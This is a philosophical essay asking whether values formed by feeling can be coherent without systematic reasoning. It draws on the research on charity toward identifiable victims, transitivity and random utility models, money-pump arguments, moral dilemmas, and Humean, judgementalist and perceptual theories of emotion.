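# Whether values formed by feeling alone can be coherent without systematic reasoning

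## The question and the argument that feeling makes values incoherent

People come to value many things by how they feel about them. They like one neighbour and distrust another, pity some strangers more than others, and find certain acts disgusting. Over the years these responses settle into priorities that nobody worked out from a principle. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such priorities can be coherent. One old answer is that they cannot, because a feeling is a response to one case at a time, so a person's feelings will conflict until the person uses reasoning to put them in order.

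In a familiar example from charity, someone sees a photograph of a hungry child, reads her name and gives generously. A week later they read that thousands of children in the same region are short of food, and give nothing. Neither response looks odd by itself, but the two are hard to defend together, since whatever made the one child worth helping is presumably true of each of the thousands. Whole publics seem to behave this way too. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Kurdish boy from Syria who had drowned on the way to the Greek island of Kos. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose 55-fold, and that the drowning of 700 refugees the following May got far less coverage.

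Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) looked for the same pattern in an experiment reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people in a university student centre five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, while others gave facts about starvation in Africa. Among participants who got no further briefing, those who received the letter about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who received the factual letter.

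This is weaker support for the everyday case than it first appears. Each participant read only one letter, so the figures compare different groups of people and don't show any single donor valuing the same lives in two ways. Readers of the girl's letter did not report significantly stronger feelings than the others, although the size of a gift followed the donor's feelings most closely among people who read about her without the briefing. *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry for this study in FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. They found an effect size of .000, with .003 as the upper end of the confidence interval, which means that the kind of victim explained practically none of the variation in people's responses. The photograph and the statistics are therefore a good illustration of what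 a conflict between values would look like, but poor evidence of how often one occurs.

### Values, feelings and impulses

A value is a lasting disposition to treat something as good or bad, important or unimportant, across many choices. Someone who values children's safety will show it in how she drives past a school, how she votes and which causes she donates to. A feeling is an emotional response to something, such as sympathy, disgust or liking. Feelings may pass in an afternoon, but a feeling that reliably returns in response to a certain kind of thing can shape enough choices to give rise to a value.

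An impulse is a momentary urge to act, and it is neither a feeling nor a value. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) describes a squash player who is losing shamefully and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The urge is different from his feeling of humiliation, because another player might feel just as humiliated without wanting to hit anyone. The urge is not a value either. The player gives the injury no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, and nothing in his other choices treats his opponent's pain as good. Some impulses do express a lasting feeling or value, as when a parent lunges to catch a falling child, but this has to be shown case by case.

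The distinction matters because incoherence is very easy to find if impulses count as values. The squash player who wants to injure his opponent at six o'clock and buys him a drink at seven would then hold contradictory values. Part of the traditional suspicion of emotion rests on treating impulses and values as the same thing. O'Leary, in *Reason and Emotion in the Moral Life*, quotes the Stoics' definition of emotions as "excessive impulses which are disobedient to reason", which already assumes that emotions are disordered.

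A lasting desire is a value only if the person also treats what they desire as good. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The inclinations persist for years and are not mysterious, but he sees no reason to act on them.

Watson himself goes further and ties valuing to *judging* a thing good, which he assigns, with Plato, to the rational part of the soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon among other philosophers who hold that desires and judgements of goodness are very different states. Read strictly, this view would make values formed by feeling alone impossible by definition, since feeling could supply only wants. Ralph Barton Perry, whom Watson cites as an opponent, held that whatever a person takes an interest in has value by that very fact. On Perry's view the squash player does value the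 blow. Both definitions settle too early whether feeling alone can form values. If a value is a disposition that shows in how a person treats things across many choices, the disposition could have grown out of either feeling or argument. Watson does give feeling some role in valuing. He points out that people value a good meal partly because they get hungry, and he grants that most emotions, such as resentment, already contain beliefs and some sort of valuation.

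Forming a value by feeling also takes mental work. Before the reader of a charity letter feels sympathy, she has recognised a face as a child's and understood that the child is hungry, and she could not say how she did either. This is automatic processing, mental work that changes a judgement without explicit steps the person could report. Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that most moral judgements form this way, as intuitions that enter consciousness with a sense of good or bad already attached.

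Systematic reasoning is the explicit comparison of cases and principles to find and remove conflicts among them. Much conscious thought is not systematic in this sense. Haidt claims that people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have reached a judgement, and someone defending a settled verdict is reasoning but is not looking for conflicts.

### Origin, coherence and goodness

In arguments about feeling and reason, people often confuse three questions about a person's values: where they come from, whether they fit together, and whether they are good. Values are coherent if they fit together. Tests of coherence include stability over time and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

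Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A man who learned in childhood to despise foreigners may despise them in every case, which makes his values on this point coherent but bad. The donor in the charity case feels an admirable sympathy for the child, but it fits badly with the rest of what she does. The origin of a person's values does not settle whether they are coherent either. A person can reason her way to two principles, such as keeping every promise and never letting a friend come to harm, and soon find that they conflict, while someone who simply likes dogs may treat all dogs alike for a lifetime.

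Small and colleagues write that there is no correct price for a life, so nobody can say that donors give too much to the child in the picture or too little to the children in the statistics. They fault people only for caring inconsistently. Before the charity letter, the other half of their participants read a brief lesson on the research, which explained that people typically react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 after the girl's letter and $1.26 after the factual one. The two kinds of victim now received nearly equal treatment, but hungry children received less money overall. The exact amounts may not replicate, but the logical point doesn't depend on them. A person can remove an inconsistency by caring less, and judging whether that is an improvement requires some further standard.

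### The four premises

The argument against values formed by feeling can be set out as follows.

1. A feeling responds to the case at hand, not to how that response fits with others.
2. Feelings about related cases will therefore conflict.
3. Only systematic reasoning can find and repair the conflicts.
4. Conflicting values are bad for whoever holds them.

The conclusion is that people should form their values by systematic reasoning.

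Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than two thousand years. Plato gave the rational part of the soul the task of judging what is good, the Stoics thought of emotion as a disturbance, and Kant, on O'Leary's account, found inclinations too variable and unstable to serve as moral motives. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith instead traced moral approval to feeling, and Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Watson explains that Hume limits reason to working out how to get what a person already wants, while Plato thinks reason itself ranks what is worth wanting. If Hume is right, the conclusion above requires something impossible, because reasoning without feeling could not produce any values.

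The modern version of the argument comes from the study of law. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that people who judge moral and legal cases in isolation produce an overall pattern they would reject if they could see it whole. This happens because people compare a case mainly with others of its own kind. An official who sets fines for unsafe workplaces thinks about other unsafe workplaces, and hardly at all about the fines for harming endangered species. Each set of fines looks sensible by itself, but comparing the two may show that the lesser wrong carries the heavier fine. In psychology, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, had already distinguished judging options one at a time from judging them together, and reviewed cases in which people's preferences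 reverse between the two.

These findings support the argument only in part, and its weakest step is from the first premise to the second. A kitchen scale weighs each bag of flour without regard to any other bag, and the weights are still consistent. Responding to one case at a time produces conflict only if the response also depends on something that ought not to matter, such as whether the letter came with a photograph. Sunstein and colleagues report that when people rank cases within a single category, such as personal injuries, their rankings tend to be coherent, and different people largely agree on them. Their judgements become less coherent when they must compare across categories, or turn a moral judgement into dollars or years in prison. The difficulty with dollars and years may have little to do with conflicting feelings. Two juries can be equally determined to punish and still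 name very different sums, because their moral sense doesn't include a rate for converting outrage into dollars. The same might be true of a donor deciding between one dollar and three. "Will conflict" is therefore too strong, and "will conflict in some identifiable places" is closer to what they found.

Sunstein and colleagues offer weaker but still important support for the claim that only systematic reasoning can repair the incoherence. They argue that large inconsistencies can last indefinitely unless somebody makes a special effort to impose coherence, and they propose "coherence commissions" to do this for the law. Juries rarely get the chance to compare cases, since the rules bar lawyers from mentioning other awards. But comparing cases does not necessarily involve reasoning from principles. Sunstein and colleagues test coherence by asking whether two judgements that made sense separately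 still make sense together, and the judgements fail if people feel a need to revise one of them. So once people see both cases, feeling could do much to make their judgements coherent. To show that only systematic reasoning can repair the incoherence, one would have to show that neither automatic processing nor simply seeing the cases together is enough.

The last premise combines two complaints, that incoherent values harm other people and that they harm the person who holds them. Sunstein and colleagues treat incoherent punishment as self-evidently unjust, and the people it wrongs are those who receive the harsher penalty, while the judge who imposed it may be untroubled. Likewise, the donor who gave to one child and ignored the thousands probably feels no distress, and her inconsistency harms the children. The classic statement of the second complaint is in Plato. Brunning (2015), in *Integration,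 Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, describes the ideal behind it, that a mind should be free of conflict because inner division impairs a person's agency and well-being, and argues against that ideal. Even in law, Mark Kelman questions whether coherence is all that important. He is one of several critics to whom Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues reply in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises are about conflicts among values and how to resolve them, while the conclusion is about how people should form values in the first place. A person could form her values by feeling and then use reasoning only where they conflict, and the premises do not rule this out. To rule it out, a defender of the argument would have to add that reasoning must replace values formed by feeling because it cannot fix them, or at least that starting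 from principles leaves fewer conflicts to resolve.

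## What it means for values to be coherent

Judging whether values formed by feeling are coherent requires knowing what would count as a conflict between them. Writers on the subject use at least four tests of coherence, often without saying which one they mean. A person can pass one test and fail another, and there are different reasons for wanting to pass each one.

### Four tests

A person's values are stable if she gives the same answer whenever she faces the same question. Someone who would rather support a refugee charity than an opera house in March, but prefers the opera house in April, does not have stable values unless something relevant has changed in between. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who trades a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learns that her favourite singer is ill, and trades back. She reverses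 her choice because of the new information, without any change in her values.

Transitivity is about how answers to different questions fit together. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. She might give these same answers every morning for forty years, and her preferences would be stable but still circular.

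Circular preferences matter because no ranking can represent them. If someone can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and her preferences are transitive, then we can give each option x a number u(x) such that she likes x at least as much as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For the coffee drinker, one lump would need a higher number than two lumps, two lumps a higher number than three, and three lumps a higher number than one, which is impossible.

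Values are independent of irrelevant features if a person's answer stays the same when only the wording, the order of the options or some other unimportant detail changes. As a familiar example of failure, Zhao notes in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that people tend to see a policy as safe when told it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but as risky when told it has a 10 per cent chance of failure. Someone's values can be stable and transitive and still fail this condition badly. For example, a donor who always prefers whichever charity comes first in the alphabet has a consistent ranking, but it is based only on spelling.

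Applying this test requires a prior view about which features matter. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to a mountaineering trip, and the mountaineering trip to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but perhaps staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" then covers two different outcomes, and the preferences are not circular. But redescribing outcomes this way could make anyone's preferences count as coherent, including the coffee drinker's. Gustafsson therefore allows a distinction between two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, and people can dispute what it is rational to care about. The donor who helps the child in the photograph and ignores the thousands is incoherent if the photograph is only a detail of presentation, but she might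 reply that being able to picture the person she is helping matters to her.

Mutual support means that a person's judgements about cases fit the general principles she accepts. In Silverman and Smith's exchange (2009) on the website AskPhilosophers, Peter Smith imagines someone who thinks that killing humans is normally wrong because it deprives them of a future life, but that early abortion is permissible. Her principle seems to forbid what her judgement allows, so she has to revise one of them or spell out the principle more carefully. Carlsmith's example combines three views: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. Someone could hold all three views for decades, rank her options transitively and be unaffected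 by changes of wording, yet still contradict herself.

Many philosophers want their judgements to be explained by principles as well as free of contradiction. They adjust their principles and judgements until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Shelly Kagan, whose argument Zhao examines, rejects "dangling" distinctions, which a person treats as morally important although nothing more general explains why they matter. Kagan's example is a slaveholder whose intuitions about when to help someone being whipped depend on skin colour. Zhao answers that most people also distinguish between drowning someone and failing to rescue them, and feel no need to derive this from anything deeper. Justification has to stop somewhere, as Kagan admits, so even the most unified moral theory contains at least one distinction that nothing further supports. A person with many unexplained judgements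 that never contradict each other is consistent, though less systematic than Kagan would like.

### When answers vary

People often answer the same question differently from one day to the next, which makes it hard to test whether their preferences are transitive. Suppose someone picks x over y, then y over z, then z over x. Her preferences may have a structural conflict, meaning one that would remain without random variation. Or she may generally prefer x to z and have picked z this time because of random variation.

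Counting circles (choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x) does little to separate random inconsistency from a lasting circular preference. Someone who ranks x above y above z, but departs from that ranking at random one time in five on each pair, will produce a circle in 16 per cent of rounds of all three choices. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will produce one in 25 per cent of rounds, and someone with a real circular preference who follows it only 60 per cent of the time on each pair will produce one in 28 per cent. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, raise this problem about earlier research on patients with damage to a frontal part of the brain that helps people assess value. Those patients had produced more circles than healthy people, but as the paper's title indicates, this can happen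 without a lasting circular preference.

The remedy is to ask each question many times. Yu and colleagues had participants make each of ten choices between artworks fifteen times. Let P(x,y) be the share of times a person picks x over y. Researchers have two main ways to define what transitivity requires of these shares.

A person satisfies the weak utility model if there is a single fixed ranking of the options such that, on every pair, she picks the higher-ranked one at least half the time. The model treats her departures from the ranking as noise. This is a low bar, because someone who follows her ranking 51 per cent of the time on every pair will pass, although her choices are barely more consistent than coin flips. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a stricter version, which requires the higher-ranked option to be picked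 nine times in ten.

The random utility model lets the ranking itself vary. It assumes that whenever the person chooses, she chooses from some transitive ranking, as if she had drawn one from a bag containing several. P(x,y) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. This restricts the shares she can produce. Any ranking that places x above y and y above z also places x above z, and rankings that do both must make up at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1 of the bag. So P(x,z) cannot be smaller than that, which gives the *triangle inequality*:

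P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

With five options, the model requires only that the inequalities hold for every set of three. Yu and colleagues note that just 5 per cent of the possible combinations of shares meet this requirement, so it is informative when a person's shares do. Regenwetter and colleagues tested moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, and all 28 people met the requirement.

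The two models can give conflicting results for the same person. Imagine a donor who gives to a children's hospital (x), an animal shelter (y) or a museum (z), and whose feelings about them change with her mood. She has three equally common moods. In one she ranks the charities xyz, in another yzx and in the third zxy.

| Ranking in this mood | Hospital (x) or shelter (y)? | Shelter (y) or museum (z)? | Museum (z) or hospital (x)? |
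|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | x | y | x |
| yzx | y | y | z |
| zxy | x | z | z |
| Overall | x, two times in three | y, two times in three | z, two times in three |

Her preferences are transitive within each mood, yet overall she favors the hospital over the shelter, the shelter over the museum, and the museum over the hospital. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with moods in place of voters. No single ranking agrees with at least half her choices on every pair, so she fails the weak utility model. She barely satisfies the random utility model, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most that model allows. If she had made each of these choices three times in four, the sum would have been 5/4, and no mixture of transitive moods could have produced it. So when a circle is equally strong on all three pairs, a strength above two-thirds is a sign of structural conflict, while a weaker circle may result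 from changing moods alone.

Someone else might fail in the opposite way. A person who picks x over y and y over z nine times in ten, but x over z only half the time, satisfies the weak utility model with the ranking xyz. She violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is greater than 1.

The donor with three moods has a problem of stability. Her preferences are already transitive whenever she sits down to give, so advising her to make them transitive would not help. She needs steadier moods, or some way of deciding which mood to trust. A researcher who recorded her mood at each choice would see this, but one who pooled all her answers would see only a circle. Pooling can also hide a circle. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on half her days, and the reverse on the other half, she chooses each option in each pair half the time. Her pooled answers then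 satisfy both models, even though her preferences were never transitive. Wasson and colleagues found a related problem in three language models, whose averaged answers gave a ranking that matched none of the separate sets of answers.

### Money pumps

The last premise of the argument against values formed by feeling was that conflicting values are bad for whoever holds them. Its best-known support is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences with the same goods she started with but less money.

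In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, an academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She could instead have B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now large. She bribes the dean with $20 to let her swap A for C, then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the same swaps could be repeated.

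The donor with three moods could lose money this way without having circular preferences, if x, y and z were things she could own and a dealer met her in the right moods. Starting with x, she would pay to swap it for y when her ranking was yzx, then y for z when it was zxy, and then z for x when it was xyz. Gustafsson excludes such cases by holding the person's preferences fixed throughout the trading. His money pump is therefore an argument for transitivity, and unstable preferences need separate treatment.

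An academic who knows the dean's plan can defeat it by reasoning backwards. If she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting B at the second step would leave her with A and $60 poorer. Stopping at C costs her only $20 and gives her a contract she prefers to A, so she buys C and refuses the later offers. Gustafsson accepts this reply and adds that a money pump is no evidence of irrationality if the exploiter knows something the victim doesn't.

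He then turns to a pump that works on people with foresight. In the dean's version, the academic would again begin with A, and she would know all the offers in advance. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $20 and end the trading. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C at no charge. She could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers. But she knows that at the last step she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At the second step she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. This makes her first choice one between B and A less $20, and if her preference for A over B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays. Her foresight now makes her lose the money. Earlier pumps of this kind relied on the victim's trusting her own rationality even after she had chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz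 (2020) call this assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Here she pays at the first step, which ends the trading, so the argument does not need that assumption.

She could also resolve beforehand to refuse all three offers and then do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. This saves her $20, but at the last step she must turn down C even though she prefers it to what she has. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational for her to choose depends only on the options still ahead of her, so having made a plan is not itself a reason to stick to it. Carlsmith takes Gustafsson's main objection to be that keeping a commitment against one's later preferences is irrational, and he isn't persuaded. People do keep promises they no longer want to keep, and they seldom think themselves irrational for it. Gustafsson could answer that someone who keeps a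 promise still prefers, on the whole, to keep it.

### Preferences with gaps

Some people who look incoherent have no preference between their options. A student offered places at a music school and a medical school might be unable to rank them, yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to the music scholarship would make her prefer the music school. If she still can't rank them after the increase, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

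She can also lose out. She gives up music school for medical school, and later gives up medical school for the same music school with a scholarship that is $100 smaller. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something strictly worse than she started with. Gustafsson uses a money pump of this form, with some further assumptions, to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

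This argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences, because nothing forces the student to make the second swap. She can adopt a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the larger scholarship, she would then refuse the smaller one, and she would lose nothing because she never preferred it to medical school. The rule protects anyone who knows which offers are coming and whose definite preferences are transitive. It doesn't help the academic with circular preferences, who must refuse a contract she likes better in order to keep A. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences also doesn't depend on completeness, although his argument for full transitivity does.

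Someone whose values were formed by feeling may care deeply about her sister and about her country without ever having ranked one above the other. This leaves a gap in her values, but she doesn't need to fill it to be safe from exploitation.

### How much harm a circle does

Even a perfect money pump gives only limited support to the premise that incoherence harms the person who is incoherent. Gustafsson argues that a person's preferences are irrational if some possible situation would force her to pay for what she could have kept for free, even if she never meets that situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that it is useful not to have them. One can therefore accept his argument and still think that the coffee drinker will come to no harm.

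Carlsmith doubts that the harm is large. People seldom trade in an exact circle without learning anything, and someone who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking than to make their preferences coherent. He also repeats a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which paying to go round a circle seems reasonable. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child, and no child than a very happy child who needs a very expensive operation. But if she had a moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would be obliged to pay for it. Believing that no operation exists, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does exist and pays for it, and finally learns that she isn't pregnant after all and pays to avoid becoming so. One reply is that having a child and neglecting an available operation is a different outcome from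 having a child when no operation exists. This may well be right, but it splits one outcome into two, as the earlier reply did with staying at home, and a defender of money pumps can't use that move freely.

Sensitivity to wording may be the greater danger in practice, because advertisers already choose their words with care, while a dean rarely has three contracts to offer and perfect knowledge of an academic's preferences. A dealer could describe an investment as 10 per cent likely to fail, buy it from someone, and then sell it back to them at a higher price by describing it as 90 per cent likely to succeed.

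### Wanting coherence without moral facts

Someone who believes in moral facts has a reason to want consistent values: facts don't contradict each other, so at least one of two contradictory moral beliefs must be false. Zhao thinks that this person may also have a reason to look for simple principles. Two students who hand in identical essays are much more likely to have worked together than to have written the same thing by chance, and a single principle behind many moral facts may be the better explanation for a similar reason. These reasons aren't available to an anti-realist, by which Zhao means someone who thinks there are no moral truths for our judgements to match. An anti-realist might decide just to do whatever feels right in each case, and Carlsmith, who writes as an anti-realist, asks what she would be missing.

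His firmest answer is that nobody can act on an outright contradiction. Nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it, or give everyone equal consideration while being especially helpful to friends. A person who says she doesn't mind being inconsistent still can't do both. Smith similarly argues that someone whose views imply that an act is both wrong and permissible gets no guidance from them. Zhao finds this argument less persuasive, because people form most everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, and applying a consistent theory such as utilitarianism can take a prohibitive amount of calculation. Both points can be true. If someone acts without difficulty from day to day while her stated principles contradict each other, she is probably not guided by those principles.

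A person can, however, live by circular preferences. She takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and does something when all three are on offer. Carlsmith considers two reasons she might have to change. She might like her values to be orderly, but order is only one of many things she cares about, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh real suffering or joy. Or she might want to avoid money pumps. Carlsmith points out that she can't break the circle without going against a preference she really had, so coherence isn't the free money that defenders of the money-pump argument make it out to be. She may care about that preference more than about the dollar she would save.

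Carlsmith also worries that one set of circular preferences leads to worse problems elsewhere. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first lottery looks better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second looks better too. If she compares lotteries by matching equally likely prizes in this way, she must prefer each lottery to the other, which is a contradiction. She could stop comparing them this way, but Carlsmith expects anyone who applied circular preferences across all their decisions to run into many such problems.

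In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith writes that a liking for order and a fear of money pumps may each play some role, but don't fully capture what feels alive to him about ethics. An anti-realist therefore has a strong reason to remove contradictions from her values. Her reason to remove circular preferences is weaker and depends on what she would have to give up.

### Conflict without incoherence

A person may have to choose between two things she values even though nothing is wrong with her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the case of Sophie, whom a guard orders to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. The same principle, that she should save her child, applies equally to both. It would be absurd to tell her she should have had a different principle.

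Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a general account of such cases in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). As Greenspan (1983) summarises it, a doctor with two patients in equal need ought to save each of them, even though he cannot save both. He isn't just unsure which one he ought to save. His moral code is still consistent if people could obey all its rules in some possible world, such as one where patients never need him at the same moment. Marcus adds that a good code will include a second-order principle that people should avoid such conflicts, which a hospital might follow by keeping another doctor on call.

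Her definition is so lenient that "keep every promise" and "break every promise" are consistent, since people could obey both in a world where nobody promised anything. A stricter definition would require a possible world in which the rules have something to apply to. That would rule out the pair of rules about promises but not the doctor's code, so her main point would still hold.

Zhao cites a similar case, Sartre's student torn between joining the resistance and staying at home with his ageing mother, as an example of commonsense morality giving inconsistent verdicts, because the student might judge both that he should join and that he should not. On Marcus's view, however, he need only judge that he ought to join and that he ought to stay. These judgments lead to a contradiction only if we add two principles, that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that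 nobody ought to do what they cannot. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle in "Ethical Consistency" (1965).

Williams also pointed out that someone who gives up one of two conflicting beliefs as false has no reason to regret it, whereas the student's obligation to his mother doesn't turn out to have been a mistake when he joins the resistance. He may reasonably regret leaving her and try to make it up to her later. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason. One possible explanation is that the reason was defeated only on this occasion. The student still values his mother's welfare, as he will show whenever he writes home or sends money, and he feels regret because he cannot act on that value now.

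This kind of regret is therefore not evidence that a person's feelings are incoherent. If a doctor treated the sicker of two patients first only when a nurse happened to mention that patient before the other, he would be incoherent whether or not he regretted anything.

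## Whether feelings can contradict one another

The first premise of the argument was that a feeling responds to the case at hand, not to how that response fits with other responses. Whether this is true depends on what a feeling contains. If sympathy for a hungry child is only a sensation, it cannot contradict indifference to another child, just as a headache cannot contradict an itch. If the sympathy includes the thought that a child's hunger is bad, it could contradict many other feelings.

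### Hume's passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. The belief that a shop is open represents the shop, so it is false if the shop is closed. Hume writes that being angry involves no more reference to another object than being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall. He thinks of contradiction as a mismatch between an idea and the thing it represents, so a state that represents nothing cannot contradict anything. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he adds that passions are complete in themselves and imply "no reference to other passions", which comes close to stating the first premise.

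On this view two passions can never be logically inconsistent, but they can pull a person in different directions. People knowingly act against their own interests, and they also hold back a violent passion to protect a long-term plan. Which passion is strong enough to win, Hume thinks, depends on the person's character or present mood. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume adds that passions felt at the same time tend to mix, and that the stronger one absorbs the weaker and grows, as when jealousy and quarrels make a lover more in love.

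Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Even then, he says, the fault lies in the judgement. He gives the example of wanting a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and no longer wanting it once someone convinces him it isn't. A preference that involves no such mistake is not contrary to reason, even if it is for a lesser good over a greater one. By this standard, the coffee drinker's circular preferences are not unreasonable, provided she is right about how each cup tastes.

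Hume's account also allows for values in the sense of lasting dispositions. He observes that once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", it usually stops causing noticeable agitation. He thinks people often mistake calm passions, such as kindness to children, for reason. A person who seems to live by a principle may therefore be acting on a feeling so settled that she no longer notices it.

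Hume's comparison of anger with thirst is less convincing. Thirst isn't directed at anyone, but a woman may be angry at her neighbour for poisoning her dog, and her anger should end if she learns that the dog died of old age. Hume can reply that the belief about the neighbour causes the anger without being part of it. But then it is hard to explain why she is angry at the neighbour and doesn't just have a racing pulse that started when she thought of him. Lacewing, reviewing five books on emotion, including Martha Nussbaum's and Bennett Helm's, finds that they share a framework in which emotions are evaluations of how things bear on a person's concerns.

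### Feelings as judgements

The most direct alternative to Hume's view is that an emotion is a judgement, or at least requires one. Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, lists Nussbaum and Robert Solomon among those who hold this view. Helm writes in *Emotions and Motivation* that philosophers in the 1970s commonly analysed fear as a belief that something is dangerous, a desire to avoid it, and something extra, such as a sinking feeling in the stomach. If emotions contain judgements, they can strictly contradict one another. Someone who is glad that a prisoner is suffering, and later sorry about the same suffering, would have judged it good and then bad.

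Fear of flying is a difficult case for this theory. InPsych's *Flying without fear* (2020) reports that most clients who seek therapy for it acknowledge that flying is extremely safe compared with driving. Philosophers call such a fear *recalcitrant* because it persists despite the person's own judgement. If fear is or requires a judgement of danger, the passenger believes both that she is in danger and that she isn't. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, explains that most philosophers think the theory portrays her as more irrational than she is. People who hold contradictory beliefs usually don't notice the conflict, but she has noticed hers, may have sought therapy to end it, and is still afraid.

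Solomon suggested that she might fear the *prospect* of flying rather than flying itself. But the same conflict remains, since she presumably also judges that the prospect of a safe flight is nothing to fear. A judgementalist could instead say that part of her believes the plane will crash. Majeed accepts that some people may have a hidden judgement of this kind, but thinks it implausible that everyone with a recalcitrant emotion does.

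Majeed also draws on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who proposed that a signal can reach the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, without first passing through the cortex. Someone could then react to a snake before consciously seeing it, and so before judging it dangerous. Judgementalists can answer that such a fast reaction isn't yet an emotion. This route also explains why someone jumps at a snake better than it explains why someone feels dread throughout a six-hour flight over the Atlantic.

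### Feelings as perceptions of value

Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring compare emotions to perceptions. On this view, fear makes a dog look dangerous much as sight makes a tomato look red. Hammond (2019), in *Feeling values*, defends a version on which emotions make people directly aware of the value of things, and so justify beliefs about it. A perception can persist against a person's better judgement without contradiction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing different ways look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. The passenger's fear might be a similar illusion about danger.

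According to Armitage, Döring concludes that the passenger's fear is not irrational in itself. She becomes irrational only if she lets it influence her actions or reasoning, for instance by taking a longer, more expensive train journey when she believes she ought to fly.

Michael Brady thinks this is too lenient. Nobody tells people to stop seeing the lines as unequal, but most of us think the passenger should either stop being afraid or change her mind about the danger. Brady argues that fear keeps her on the lookout for threats and prepares her body to act, so it wastes effort and inclines her towards a belief she has already rejected. Armitage replies that an inclination isn't a failure of reason. Someone may briefly feel like putting a hand into a campfire without being irrational, and a frightened passenger who boards anyway seems to deserve credit.

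According to Armitage, the irrationality lies in the thinking that fear leads to. The passenger may spend the flight working out how to reach the exit after a crash. She doesn't have to believe the plane will crash, but she plans as if it will, without any good reason. Cabin crew also rehearse for crashes they don't expect, but they have a good reason, because it is their job to be ready.

The passenger values her life as much in the air as on the ground, and her fear conflicts with her judgement only about whether the plane threatens it. If she drove across the country to be safer, she would be choosing the more dangerous journey. Hume would call this choosing the wrong means, and a psychologist who saw only her choices might wrongly conclude that she cared less about her life when travelling by car.

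### Mixed feelings

Ambivalence comes closer to a conflict of values. Wringe's *Ambivalence for Cognitivists* discusses a case from Greenspan's 1980 paper "A Case of Mixed Feelings". Patricia hopes to head her department and has a friendly rivalry with her colleague Ian. When Ian gets the post, she is disappointed and happy at the same time. If emotions are judgements, she seems to judge his promotion both terrible and good.

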